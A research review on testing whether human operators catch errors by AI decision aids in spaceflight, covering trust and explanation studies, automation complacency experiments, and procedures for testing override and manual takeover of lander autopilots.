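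Josan also compared trust scores, which averaged 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 when HERA participants worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a crew. The gap of 4.7 points between the laboratory and the individual HERA sessions could easily be chance, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1. It therefore doesn't show that experts trust the assistant less than novices do. The higher score in the group sessions is also hard to interpret. At least in the first mission, these sessions came after the individual ones and used harder faults, so familiarity, difficulty or teamwork could explain the change.

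For a programme deciding whether to rely on such an assistant, the HERA result deserves more weight than the laboratory one because the HERA participants were closer to real crews. The main lesson is that the choice of participants matters, since a test on students alone would have greatly overestimated how much time Daphne-AT saves.

### Whether Daphne's explanations helped

NASA requires decision aids to explain their reasoning, and the Texas A&M group tested whether explanations help. In the 2025 experiment, each of the 30 participants used Daphne in one session with explanations of its recommendations and one without. With explanations, participants diagnosed faults better and reported more trust, better situation awareness and greater confidence in their answers.

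A later paper, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), gave participants basic explanations in one session and advanced ones in the other. Basic explanations described the likelihood of a diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave it as a number and added a detailed justification. In each session, Daphne's diagnosis was clear-cut for half of the faults and uncertain for the other half.

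Participants did worse on every measure when Daphne was uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped most in those cases. That is encouraging, because uncertain diagnoses most need a human check. Participants received the numbers and justifications together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no session without explanations, so it only compared more detailed explanations with less detailed ones.

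### Better judgement or more acceptance

Researchers disagree about what results like these mean. Some argue that an explanation helps the operator check the diagnosis. If the aid reports a faulty valve because the flow has dropped, for example, the operator can look at the flow. Others argue that an explanation mainly makes a recommendation more persuasive, and that a wrong diagnosis can come with reasons that sound as good as those for a right one.

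Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, suggested that explanations could help establish trust and make crews more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. Greater trust and compliance are beneficial only when the recommendation is right.

Better average performance doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an aid gives ten diagnoses, of which eight are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts six of the eight right ones and rejects one of the two wrong ones, making seven good decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts all ten and makes eight good decisions. The score has improved, but the operator now misses every error. A better measure of judgement is the difference between two acceptance rates:

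discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Without explanations, this is 75 − 50, or 25 percentage points. With them it is 100 − 100, or zero.

The 2025 experiment has evidence both that explanations improve judgement and that they merely persuade. Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with explanations, which persuasion alone would achieve only where the assistant was right. But their trust also rose with explanations and did not fall significantly when the assistant was less accurate, as one would expect if explanations made it more convincing regardless of its quality. The 2026 result supports the view that explanations improve judgement, since more detail helped most where the diagnosis was least certain. However, an uncertain diagnosis may still be correct, so a direct answer would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

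Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) came closer to measuring this with a simulated Mars landing in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. They recruited 90 members of the US public online for each of two phases and did not require relevant experience. Each participant played a commander in Mars orbit who had to approve or abort a probe's landing, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer" whose answers the researchers had written in advance.

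Participants first made their own decision from six charts of the proposed trajectory, then saw the computer's advice and made a final decision. Some received background on the satellites, the weather and the entry angle before they saw the charts. In the first phase, the computer's advice was always right. In the second, it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under a particular weather condition that participants had to discover.

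When the computer was always right, the background information made little difference, and final agreement was about 90 per cent in every group. When the computer was wrong, participants with more background were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it, though agreement fell only towards 40 per cent. They also tended to agree more often with right advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so the trust questionnaire alone would have missed the improvement.

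Srivastava and colleagues argue that an explanation given after a recommendation makes people work backwards from the AI's answer, whereas background given first lets them form their own view. The experiment supports showing people the background but is weaker evidence about the order, because the comparison group never received it and so couldn't have identified the bad weather however carefully they thought. The task also had no time limit, and the extra information took more mental effort to use, so the benefit might shrink during a real descent.

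Together, these experiments support showing the readings behind a diagnosis and stating its uncertainty, but they don't justify counting an explanation as a safeguard against AI errors. To test whether it is one, the team should give participants right and wrong diagnoses, with and without explanations, and compare how well they tell right from wrong in each condition. The team should also record which readings participants open. If they open fewer when an explanation is available, they are using the explanation instead of the evidence.

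### Newer assistants

Work on newer assistants has concentrated on the software. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) presents SpaceHMchat, a chat assistant that works through power-system problems step by step and calls other programs to detect faults. Its developers ran 50 test tasks and checked the 350 reasoning steps it used to identify the power system's operating condition. All the steps were correct, though one included redundant information.

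This is a strong result for the assistant on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether an operator who reads such reasoning every day would notice an error. If the steps are nearly always correct, the operator gets little practice in finding a wrong one, and a fluent paragraph may be harder to question than a bare alarm. A test could insert one false step into otherwise sound reasoning and ask the operator to find it.

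A prototype from October 2026 addresses part of this problem by separating what the system has observed from what it has inferred. When a diagnosis is unresolved, the system asks a crew member or a robot to collect the missing evidence, revises its hypotheses and leaves the crew to authorise a response. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) reports that the demonstration showed the parts work together, but that any effect on human performance has yet to be measured. The developers suggest measuring it in CHAPEA, a NASA habitat for simulated Mars missions.

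### Commanding an autonomous spacecraft from the ground

Flight controllers need a different kind of understanding from a crew with a faulty scrubber, because they tell an autonomous spacecraft what they want and later have to work out what it did. On a conventional mission, controllers send a fixed sequence of commands and compare the telemetry with one predicted outcome. If the spacecraft can change its own plan, many outcomes may be correct, and it can be hard to tell a fault from a sensible decision. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues examined this problem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*.

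Researchers designed tools for an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Before sending a plan, controllers would enter their goals, priorities and uncertainties, such as how likely a camera is to reset. The software would then simulate 10,000 possible outcomes and group similar ones. After the spacecraft acted, controllers would compare the telemetry with these groups and look for an explanation of each onboard decision.

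Some of the information behind a decision may never reach Earth, because the link can't carry every image the AI analysed. The researchers therefore developed software that compares possible explanations. For example, a sudden jump in a magnetic reading could mean that the field has changed or that the sensor is faulty. The software selects the explanation that fits all the data with the least error. Controllers would still need to remember that this is an inference, so a good test would include a case in which the best-fitting explanation is wrong.

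Six people tried mock-ups of the planning and analysis tools over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects, and the other two were on the research team and already knew the scenario. In the scenario, the group learned of a new plume on Triton and planned to photograph it only if the spacecraft's software found it was still there. The plume was still active, and the spacecraft photographed it. The researchers then introduced a camera reset, so the spacecraft could photograph only the less important of the features already in the plan. The participants had to work out what had happened.

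They generally completed the work, and their comments show what such operators need:

- **Realistic predictions early on.** The group began by assuming that the spacecraft could not make all three observations. Detailed simulations, which they saw only later, gave it a 2 per cent chance. One scientist said that learning this after a month of debate could have meant "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".
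- **A way to compare outcomes.** Participants switched between a summary of the possible outcomes and the details of one plan to see where it might run short of time or power.
- **Predictions to set against incomplete data.** A spacecraft engineer thought that the groups of outcomes could suggest what the onboard planner had chosen before the full record arrived.
- **Agreed priorities.** Adding the new observation cut the chance of completing one scientist's existing observation from almost 100 to 70 per cent, and the group looked for a compromise that would avoid using the autonomy.

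The study provides little evidence of whether participants understood what the spacecraft was doing. A researcher operated the mock-ups at their request, and the findings come from discussions and written comments. Nobody scored the group's reconstruction against what the simulated spacecraft had done. The scenario would adapt well to a scored test, in which controllers could receive telemetry with gaps, state which targets the spacecraft had photographed and why, and rate their confidence in each answer. Confident wrong answers would be the most worrying, because controllers would base the next plan on them.

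An interview study of Mars rover staff helps explain why this work is difficult. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, spoke to ten people who had worked on Curiosity or Perseverance. They found that scientists and engineers gradually work out the purpose of a plan through repeated negotiation, and that some staff spend much of their time translating between the two groups. The study did not involve an autonomous system, but it suggests a problem for AI planning. Controllers now understand a plan partly because they argued over it. If software produces the plan, they may receive it without having heard the reasons for it.

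### The AI-planned Perseverance drives

In December 2025, AI software took over part of this work by planning drives for the Perseverance rover. Engineers tested the plans on a virtual copy of the rover. This test could reveal commands that the rover would handle badly, and the drives then showed that the checked plans worked on Mars.

The virtual rover simulation did not test human understanding. It can reveal an unsafe command that no engineer could have spotted, and engineers can approve a safe route without knowing why the model chose it. That may be acceptable for a rover, since the team has time to run the simulation before the rover moves. The simulation offers less protection if it and the AI both treat soft sand as firm ground, because then only a person who questions the terrain will stop the real drive.

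JPL could test for this with the same equipment. Rover planners would review AI-planned routes before seeing the simulation results. Most routes would be sound, but a few would cross ground that the AI had misjudged. The planners would explain why each route turned where it did, mark any part they wanted to change and predict where the rover might slip. The team would compare the planners' changes with the simulation results and count the hazards that only the planners had found.

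## Testing whether operators notice when the AI is wrong

The proposed Perseverance test would count the hazards that rover planners find in AI-planned routes. It would also need to count the sound routes they change unnecessarily, because appropriate reliance includes accepting good plans.

### Counting four outcomes

An operator can accept or reject an AI's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. "Advice" here means any AI output the operator could block, such as a diagnosis, a plan or a steering command.

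Suppose a diagnosis aid is wrong five times in 100. The operator rejects 80 per cent of the wrong diagnoses and 10 per cent of the right ones:

| | Aid is right (95) | Aid is wrong (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 85.5 | 1 |
| Operator rejects | 9.5 | 4 |

The operator overrides the aid 13.5 times, and most of those overrides are mistakes:

mistaken share = 9.5 / (9.5 + 4) ≈ 0.70

A test report that gave only the 80 per cent detection rate would hide this. The operator also makes 10.5 wrong decisions per 100, while the aid alone makes five. Supervision can still be worthwhile. The operator prevents four errors and adds 9.5 unnecessary overrides, so if each rejection of a wrong diagnosis leads to the right repair, supervision reduces total harm whenever a missed error does more than about 2.4 times the harm of an unnecessary override. A wrong diagnosis that could empty an oxygen tank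 easily meets that condition if an unnecessary override leads only to five minutes of checking. An unnecessary abort during a lunar landing does much more harm than that delay.

The share of overrides that are mistaken depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If the same operator supervised an aid that erred once in 1,000 diagnoses, more than 99 per cent of the overrides would be mistaken. In a simulator session where the team made 20 of every 100 diagnoses wrong, only a third would be. The team should therefore measure how often operators reject correct diagnoses and how often they reject wrong ones, then use those rates and the error rate it expects in service to calculate the share of overrides that would be mistaken.

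Rejection rates can also change without any improvement in judgement. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates how well people tell right from wrong from how readily they reject:

sensitivity = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The operator in the example scores 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Suppose a stern briefing makes the same operator reject 95 per cent of wrong diagnoses and 32 per cent of right ones. Detection looks much better, but sensitivity is still about 2.1 because the operator has only become more suspicious. A participant who meets only one wrong diagnosis can't have a meaningful individual detection rate, so the team has to pool the first failures across the whole group.

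Experiments outside spaceflight have found that people can rely on automation too much or too little. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) reported that people doing a simulated air traffic control task were more accurate with an aid than when working manually if the aid was right, but made more errors if it was wrong. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, participants were about as confident in their own judgement as in a system that was significantly better than they were, a belief that will lead people to override good advice.

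Researchers can also discard important cases when they clean their data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to classify shapes using aids of different reliability. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong, reasoning that these students had not engaged with the task. That exclusion may suit a study of decision speed, but those students' errors would be the main finding in a safety test.

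### What students checked before accepting a diagnosis

The evidence closest to spaceflight comes from AutoCAMS, the simulated cabin air system with a diagnosis aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments with it. The aid followed a script, so the researchers decided when it would be wrong.

In one experiment, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also recommended actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions after the student confirmed them. The researchers trained everyone for several hours and tested their knowledge. They told the students with aids that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

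The simulation hid the tank levels, flow readings and history graphs until a student clicked on them, and showed each one for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore compare what students opened with what they needed:

| Difficulty of confirming the fault | What a full check required | Share of the check completed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Two readings | 97.6% |
| Medium | Three or four readings | 93.1% |
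| High | Two readings and two trial adjustments to the system | 91.1% |

Most students checked the diagnoses thoroughly while the aid worked correctly. Over time, they stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, and kept opening the essential ones. Students whose aid also carried out repairs were less thorough. On the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but often skipped the trial adjustments, which took longer. They ordered repairs after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses.

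After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43 per cent) accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The aid had raised accuracy on ordinary faults to nearly 100 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group, so the aided students' weakness was almost entirely in accepting wrong advice rather than rejecting correct advice.

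This miss rate should not be used as a numerical estimate for astronauts. Manzey and colleagues report that earlier studies with the same kind of task found rates from 21 to 75 per cent. Such a wide range among similar students in similar simulations suggests that the rate depends heavily on details of the training, the fault and the display.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Only the other seven had accepted it without checking, which is the usual explanation for this error.

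The time spent on each reading explains part of the difference. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. They had kept checking the readings but apparently no longer took in what they saw.

Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation with 88 other students, all using the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had looked at and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

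- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four believed that the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much lower.
- One had seen and understood the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, although the groups are small and students answered after committing to a decision.

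A test team therefore needs more than a log of clicks. In the Berlin sleep-loss experiment, a log would have shown that the rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped readings, but it would not have revealed the problem with the 11 students who looked at the readings without taking in what they showed. Eye tracking has the same limitation because it shows only where an operator looked. Along with the log, the team needs to record the time spent on each reading and ask the operator what the reading meant.

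### When the aid stops helping altogether

An aid can also fail by giving no advice, which tests something different from wrong advice. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of support for faults in a simulated cabin atmosphere. The lowest level was a computerised guide to finding the fault. The middle level diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. The highest also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The support failed completely in 10 per cent of the trials.

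The time needed to identify a fault increased more at the middle level of automation than at the highest, although the researchers had expected the highest level to leave people least prepared. This may be because people at the highest level did not have to carry out the recovery and, judging by records of what they looked at, used the time to study the fault.

Manzey and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The highest level of automation allowed a fixed period for a veto, so its users had time to check, while users of the middle level may have felt they did not. The participants also improved a lot with practice. The experiment shows that operators can supervise a highly automated design well, but it can't separate the effect of the automation from that of the extra time. It also provides little evidence about whether operators would reject wrong advice, because they know something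 is missing when the aid gives none.

### Complacency

Researchers call poor monitoring of automation "complacency". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than a suitable standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Complacency occurs in both experts and novices.

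The evidence fits divided attention better than the laziness that the word "complacency" suggests. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had several tasks monitored highly reliable automation poorly, while people with nothing else to do monitored it equally well at every level of reliability. People shift their attention to the manual task, which will certainly go wrong if they neglect it. In other experiments, putting the automated task in the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. A test in which the operator only has to watch the AI will therefore tend to find little complacency.

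Checking less can be sensible. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses and a full check takes 20 seconds, an operator who checks every diagnosis spends more than five and a half hours for each error the aid makes. That is worth the time if the error could kill the crew, but not if it would only delay an experiment. A team that wants to call an operator complacent therefore has to say beforehand how much checking each kind of decision deserves. Otherwise, it will label people complacent only when an error gets through, and miss those who checked just as little but were lucky.

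### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Designers want to know how much automation they can add before supervision suffers. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The work was divided into four stages, which are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given stage or takes over a later one.

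The experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the designs within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if the more automated design always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower. Three designs make three pairs, so if the more automated design scores higher in two pairs and lower in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

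| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. NASA describes the same trade-off in training slides for engineers, and adds that transparent automation can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness.

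One of the 18 experiments, by Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok, tested automated help for operating a space robotic arm and gave unusually clear results. Each increase in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but reduced situation awareness. These results are rankings, so they do not show how many more errors an astronaut would miss.

The same limit applies to the whole meta-analysis. The average of −0.34 measures how consistently performance after a breakdown fell as automation increased, not whether people lost one second or one minute. The analysis also weighted small and large experiments equally, and only three of the 18 experiments included experts.

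There were exceptions too. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. In the 56-student cabin experiment, the share who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the groups: six of 14 students given only a diagnosis, seven given recommendations and five given automatic repairs. More automation did have a drawback once the aid was gone, because students who had used automatic repairs failed to improve at keeping the oxygen in range by hand, while the other aided groups improved considerably with practice.

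The meta-analysis suggests that the danger rises most when automation goes beyond analysing a situation and starts to choose the action. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure comes from only two of the six experiments. Both were done in Berlin with the simulated cabin, and one was the study of sleep loss. It is reasonable to look for problems at this boundary, but the evidence is too narrow to make it a design rule for spacecraft.

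### The challenge from professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the trade-off applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, described four studies that led them to lose confidence in such models. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they also question whether existing data can support design decisions in complex workplaces.

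Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the nuclear experiment found no effect of the degree of automation, but deny that it properly tested the trade-off. Their objection is reasonable, because a trade-off needs a benefit as well as a drawback, and if operators performed much the same with every design, the designs may not have differed in ways that mattered to them. But the critics also have a reasonable point, because a designer choosing between two realistic systems may find that those systems don't differ in ways that matter to operators either.

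Neither side has settled what would happen in a spacecraft. Professional operators know their systems well enough to diagnose faults without help, which could protect them from a bad aid but also limit what they gain from a good one. Trained crews in NASA's HERA habitat gained less speed from the Daphne-AT assistant than students did, which fits that pattern. A lunar lander's crew may differ, because they would have years of training but little experience of real descents. A programme should use the trade-off to choose which designs to compare, then test them with its own operators instead of predicting the result from the degree of automation.

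### Rating trust during the task

Asking operators how much they trust an AI may reveal when they have stopped checking it. Most studies ask after each trial, when the participant already knows how it ended. A continuous rating lets participants change their answer at any moment, so researchers can match each change to what the AI was doing.

*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 65 students told a robot arm in a simulated space station where to put coloured blocks. The robot used one of two control programs, named on the screen. "Gamma" always placed the block correctly, while "Echo" misplaced it half the time. Each student completed ten trials of four blocks and could move a trust slider from 0 to 100 at any time.

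Slider ratings varied with performance. When students changed their rating, it rose by an average of 16.3 points with Gamma and fell by 14.7 with Echo. But they changed it in only 556 of 2,061 blocks, mostly the last block of a trial.

The researchers also modelled the timing of the ratings with a hazard rate, the chance that a student who had not yet moved the slider would do so in the next moment. In their model, once the robot has placed the block, this rate becomes about seven times as high (e^1.97) for the first three blocks in a trial and about ten times as high (e^2.34) for the last. Students mainly waited to see the result before rating. In the exit survey, 85 per cent of the answers gave accuracy or the placement of the blocks as a reason for changing trust.

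Continuous ratings can therefore show how people react to an error they have seen, but they are much less useful for predicting whether someone will catch the next one. A misplaced coloured block is also obvious, whereas a plausible wrong diagnosis may never cause a visible failure during the session, in which case people have no reason to move the slider.

The 88-student cabin experiment gives another reason for caution, because students' trust ratings rose without the students becoming careless. Trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover, but checking did not decline as trust recovered. Students who had seen the early error completed 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks on later correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not.

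### One operator and many satellites

Software that controls a satellite by itself could let a few people supervise many satellites. That is one aim of STARS, the US Air Force programme whose satellites combine a learned controller with a runtime guard. The operator's role is to supervise, which the programme calls being "on the loop".

More satellites leave less time for each decision. Suppose each satellite makes six decisions an hour that should be checked, and each check takes 25 seconds. Checking 20 satellites would take 50 minutes of every hour. Checking 30 would take 75 minutes, so the operator would have to skip at least a fifth of the decisions even with no other work. At the 10 per cent rate of unnecessary overrides in the earlier example, an operator who checked all 20 satellites would also override about 11 correct decisions an hour.

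Hobbs and colleagues designed an interface that is meant to move some of this work to the planning stage. The operator states a preference, such as saving time or saving fuel, and the software shows several possible courses with their expected trajectories. The operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan. On other screens, the operator can drag safety limits into order of priority, change their values, switch some off and open a card that explains how each works. A timeline shows when the guard stepped in and why, for example to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft.

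The team worked with members of the US Space Force on the design. The team had hoped to let operators adjust the balance between mission goals during flight, but the method was not mature enough. Operators instead choose among networks trained in advance with different priorities, which gives them predictable options but less control once a network is running.

These features are sensible, and they rightly aim for operators to trust the system when it performs well and recognise when it is outside the conditions it was trained for. Hobbs and colleagues left detailed analysis of the interface's effectiveness to future work, so it is unknown whether it achieves this. Their basic concept also pairs one operator with one satellite, so even a successful test of it would not show how many satellites a person could handle.

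The timeline will draw the operator's attention to satellites whose guards are active, but it will not show an AI error that breaks no safety limit. To test whether operators miss such errors, the team could trigger the guard on one satellite repeatedly for a harmless reason while another satellite photographs the wrong object. It could run the same failure with one, five and 20 satellites, and record how many operators notice the wrong object and how many interrupt satellites that are working properly.

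### Which remedies help

Letting operators experience a failure has the best direct evidence. In the 88-student experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all 88 received one at the end. Only two of the 44 who had seen the earlier error accepted the final diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. A verbal warning was much less effective. Every student with an aid in the 56-student experiment received one, and 43 per cent still followed the wrong diagnosis.

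The size of the benefit is uncertain, since a simple calculation from those counts puts the reduction anywhere between about 3 and 29 percentage points. The two failures were also at most a couple of hours apart, while an astronaut might train months before the flight. The published results also don't show how many correct diagnoses the experienced students rejected, so greater suspicion could explain some of the improvement. They did not take significantly longer than the other students to check the aid.

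If a programme adopts this training, its test participants should receive it too, and the test should use a different failure from the ones they practised.

Requiring cross-checks is less convincing as a remedy if operators only have to open the right displays. Across the two cabin experiments, 29 students with an aid accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had already opened everything they needed, so they would have followed the rule and still made the error. A stricter rule could require the operator to enter the nitrogen flow and state whether it fits the diagnosis. That would have made the three students who thought a low flow was normal compare it with the diagnosis. The stricter rule needs its own test, though, because it takes longer and people might learn to enter numbers as inattentively as they once read them.

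A laboratory visual search task gives some support for asking operators for their judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Rieger and Manzey, in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, found that an aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. But the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. Asking first suits a slow leak better than a landing, where operators could use up the available time forming their own view.

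Better displays may help people make sense of what they check. Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman (2002) reported a benefit from an integrated display in the simulated spaceflight task in *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management*. If a display showed the nitrogen flow beside the value the diagnosis predicts, the operator would not have to remember one while looking for the other. This would not help if both numbers came from the same faulty sensor.

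Feedback is meant to correct the opposite error, when people reject good advice because they overrate themselves. The researchers who found this overconfidence expected feedback to correct it, but their results only partly supported that expectation. Feedback is also hard to provide in flight, because it may be hours before anyone knows whether an override was justified.

Reducing automation would probably help crews who have to work by hand after a breakdown. But the cabin evidence suggests it would do little to stop them accepting wrong diagnoses. Students whose aid only named the fault accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those whose aid made the repairs, and they took longer over routine faults.

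## Testing override and manual takeover

An operator who sees that the AI is wrong still has to stop it. The control may be out of reach, the software may return to its old plan a moment later, or the vehicle may lurch when the pilot takes over. An override test should therefore continue until the vehicle is safe and the operator knows who or what is controlling it.

### Four kinds of override

Suppose a lander's AI starts descending towards a slope that is too steep to land on. The crew could respond in four ways:

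- **Veto:** they block one action, such as a change of course, and the AI continues with the rest of its work.
- **Abort:** they end the landing, and software flies the lander back to orbit.
- **Changed target:** they choose another site, and the AI flies there.
- **Takeover:** an astronaut flies the lander by hand.

Software does the flying in all but the last. The dispute over SpaceX's lunar lander is partly about whether a changed target is enough. Each kind of override has to pass the same five checks, but the checks look for different things:

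| Check | Veto | Abort | Changed target | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can reach the control | Before the AI acts | In gloves, strapped in | Without searching through menus | With a hand already near the controller |
| The AI yields | It does not repeat the blocked command | It does not resume the landing | It does not return to the old site | Its commands no longer reach the thrusters |
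| The vehicle stays stable | It is safe without the blocked action | It has the height and propellant to climb | It can turn without tilting too far | It does not jolt at the switch |
| The operator knows who is in control | The AI is still flying | The abort software is flying | The AI is still flying | The pilot knows which motions are manual |
| Control can be handed back | The AI's next plan allows for the veto | The AI can take over again in orbit | The crew can change the site again | The AI starts from the vehicle's present state |

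A veto usually has a deadline. If the AI acts unless someone objects within ten seconds, an operator who is too busy to respond approves the action by default. The test should include runs in which the countdown starts while the operator is answering the radio.

To check that the AI yields to an override, the team has to keep the original fault in place afterward. A planner that ranked a dangerous site first because of a bad map will probably rank it first again a second later. If the simulator clears the fault as soon as the operator responds, the team will never see this repeated ranking.

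The vehicle's stability during a takeover depends on how control switches from the AI to the pilot. Suppose the AI is tilting the lander by 8 degrees to slow it down, and the pilot's hand controller is centred. If the software treats a centred controller as a command to fly upright, the lander will swing 8 degrees before the pilot does anything. Engineers can avoid this by having the manual mode start from the vehicle's current attitude, but the test should include takeovers during hard manoeuvres to confirm that this works.

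A good way to check whether pilots know who is in control is to ask, "If you let go of the hand controller now, what will the lander do?" A runtime guard that stays active during manual flying complicates the answer because it may change the pilot's commands, and a pilot who doesn't know this could think a thruster is broken.

It is easy to forget to test handing control back, because the emergency seems to be over. Many conventional controllers add up past errors to correct a steady drift. If that sum keeps growing while a person is flying, the controller may give a large, wrong command when the pilot reconnects it. With a learned controller, the pilot may hand back the lander at a speed or angle that never occurred in training, so the team should collect the states in which pilots hand back control and run the network from each. The operator may also take time to recover. In three experiments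 outside spaceflight, with 120 people doing several computer tasks at once, workload stayed raised after control of a task passed between the person and the automation.

### A takeover test, step by step

The following procedure tests takeover in a lander simulator:

1. The team sets the pass marks and trains each pilot to the standard expected on the mission.
2. The pilot supervises several normal automatic landings, with the gauges and radio calls that a real descent would involve.
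3. On a later approach, the AI begins to steer off course at a height the pilot can't predict. The simulator records when the first sign appears on the display.
4. The pilot takes over. The simulator records the first movement of the hand controller and the moment when the AI's commands stop reaching the thrusters.
5. The pilot flies to a landing or aborts, with the fault still present. The simulator records the path and the propellant used.
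6. Throughout the descent, the pilot presses a button when a light comes on and calls out the altitude, the remaining fuel and any hazards.
7. On some runs, the team clears the fault once the vehicle is steady and asks the pilot to hand control back.
8. The pilot rates the vehicle's handling, and rates workload separately for the periods before, during and after the switch.
9. The team adds approaches in which the AI is right but looks wrong, and others in which it announces the takeover in advance.

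The team needs to record when the vehicle returns to a safe path and stays there, as well as when the pilot makes the first input. The first input is simple to time, but the pilot who responds first may take longer to regain control. For example, a pilot who grabs the controller after four seconds but pushes it the wrong way may need another 15 seconds to recover, while one who waits seven seconds may have the lander steady at 12 seconds.

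Tracking error is the gap between where the vehicle should be pointing or moving and what it is doing. Researchers often report the mean square error:

mean square error = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

Here *e* is the error at each of *n* moments. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 degrees give a mean square error of 4, while errors of 0, 0 and 6 degrees have the same average but give 12. The measure penalises large errors heavily even when they are brief, which suits a lander because it can tip over within a second.

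The team should compare the propellant the pilot used with what a working autopilot would have needed from the same position. Otherwise, the team will blame the pilot for propellant use that the faulty AI had already made necessary. The light measures the pilot's spare attention, and the callouts show whether the pilot still knows the lander's state while concentrating on steering.

Comparing announced and unannounced takeovers shows how much of the delay comes from surprise. If pilots steady the lander 5 seconds after an announced switch but 16 seconds after the first sign of an unannounced fault, they spent about 11 seconds noticing the fault, understanding it and deciding what to do. A better hand controller could cut only part of the remaining 5 seconds.

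### Rating how a vehicle flies by hand

NASA requires the Cooper-Harper scale for the handling rating. The pilot answers up to three questions, starting with whether the vehicle is controllable. If it isn't, the rating is 10. The second question is whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload (a no means 7 to 9), and the third is whether the vehicle is satisfactory without improvement (a no means 4 to 6). A pilot who answers yes to all three chooses 1, 2 or 3, which engineers call Level 1.

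The result depends on how the team defines adequate and desired performance before the test. Adequate performance is good enough to complete the task, and desired performance is better than that. A Level 1 rating requires desired performance, so if the team defines desired performance as landing within ten metres of the target instead of three, the same vehicle may move from a 4 to a 3. The steps between ratings aren't equal, so an average can mislead, and the team should report how many ratings fall in each level.

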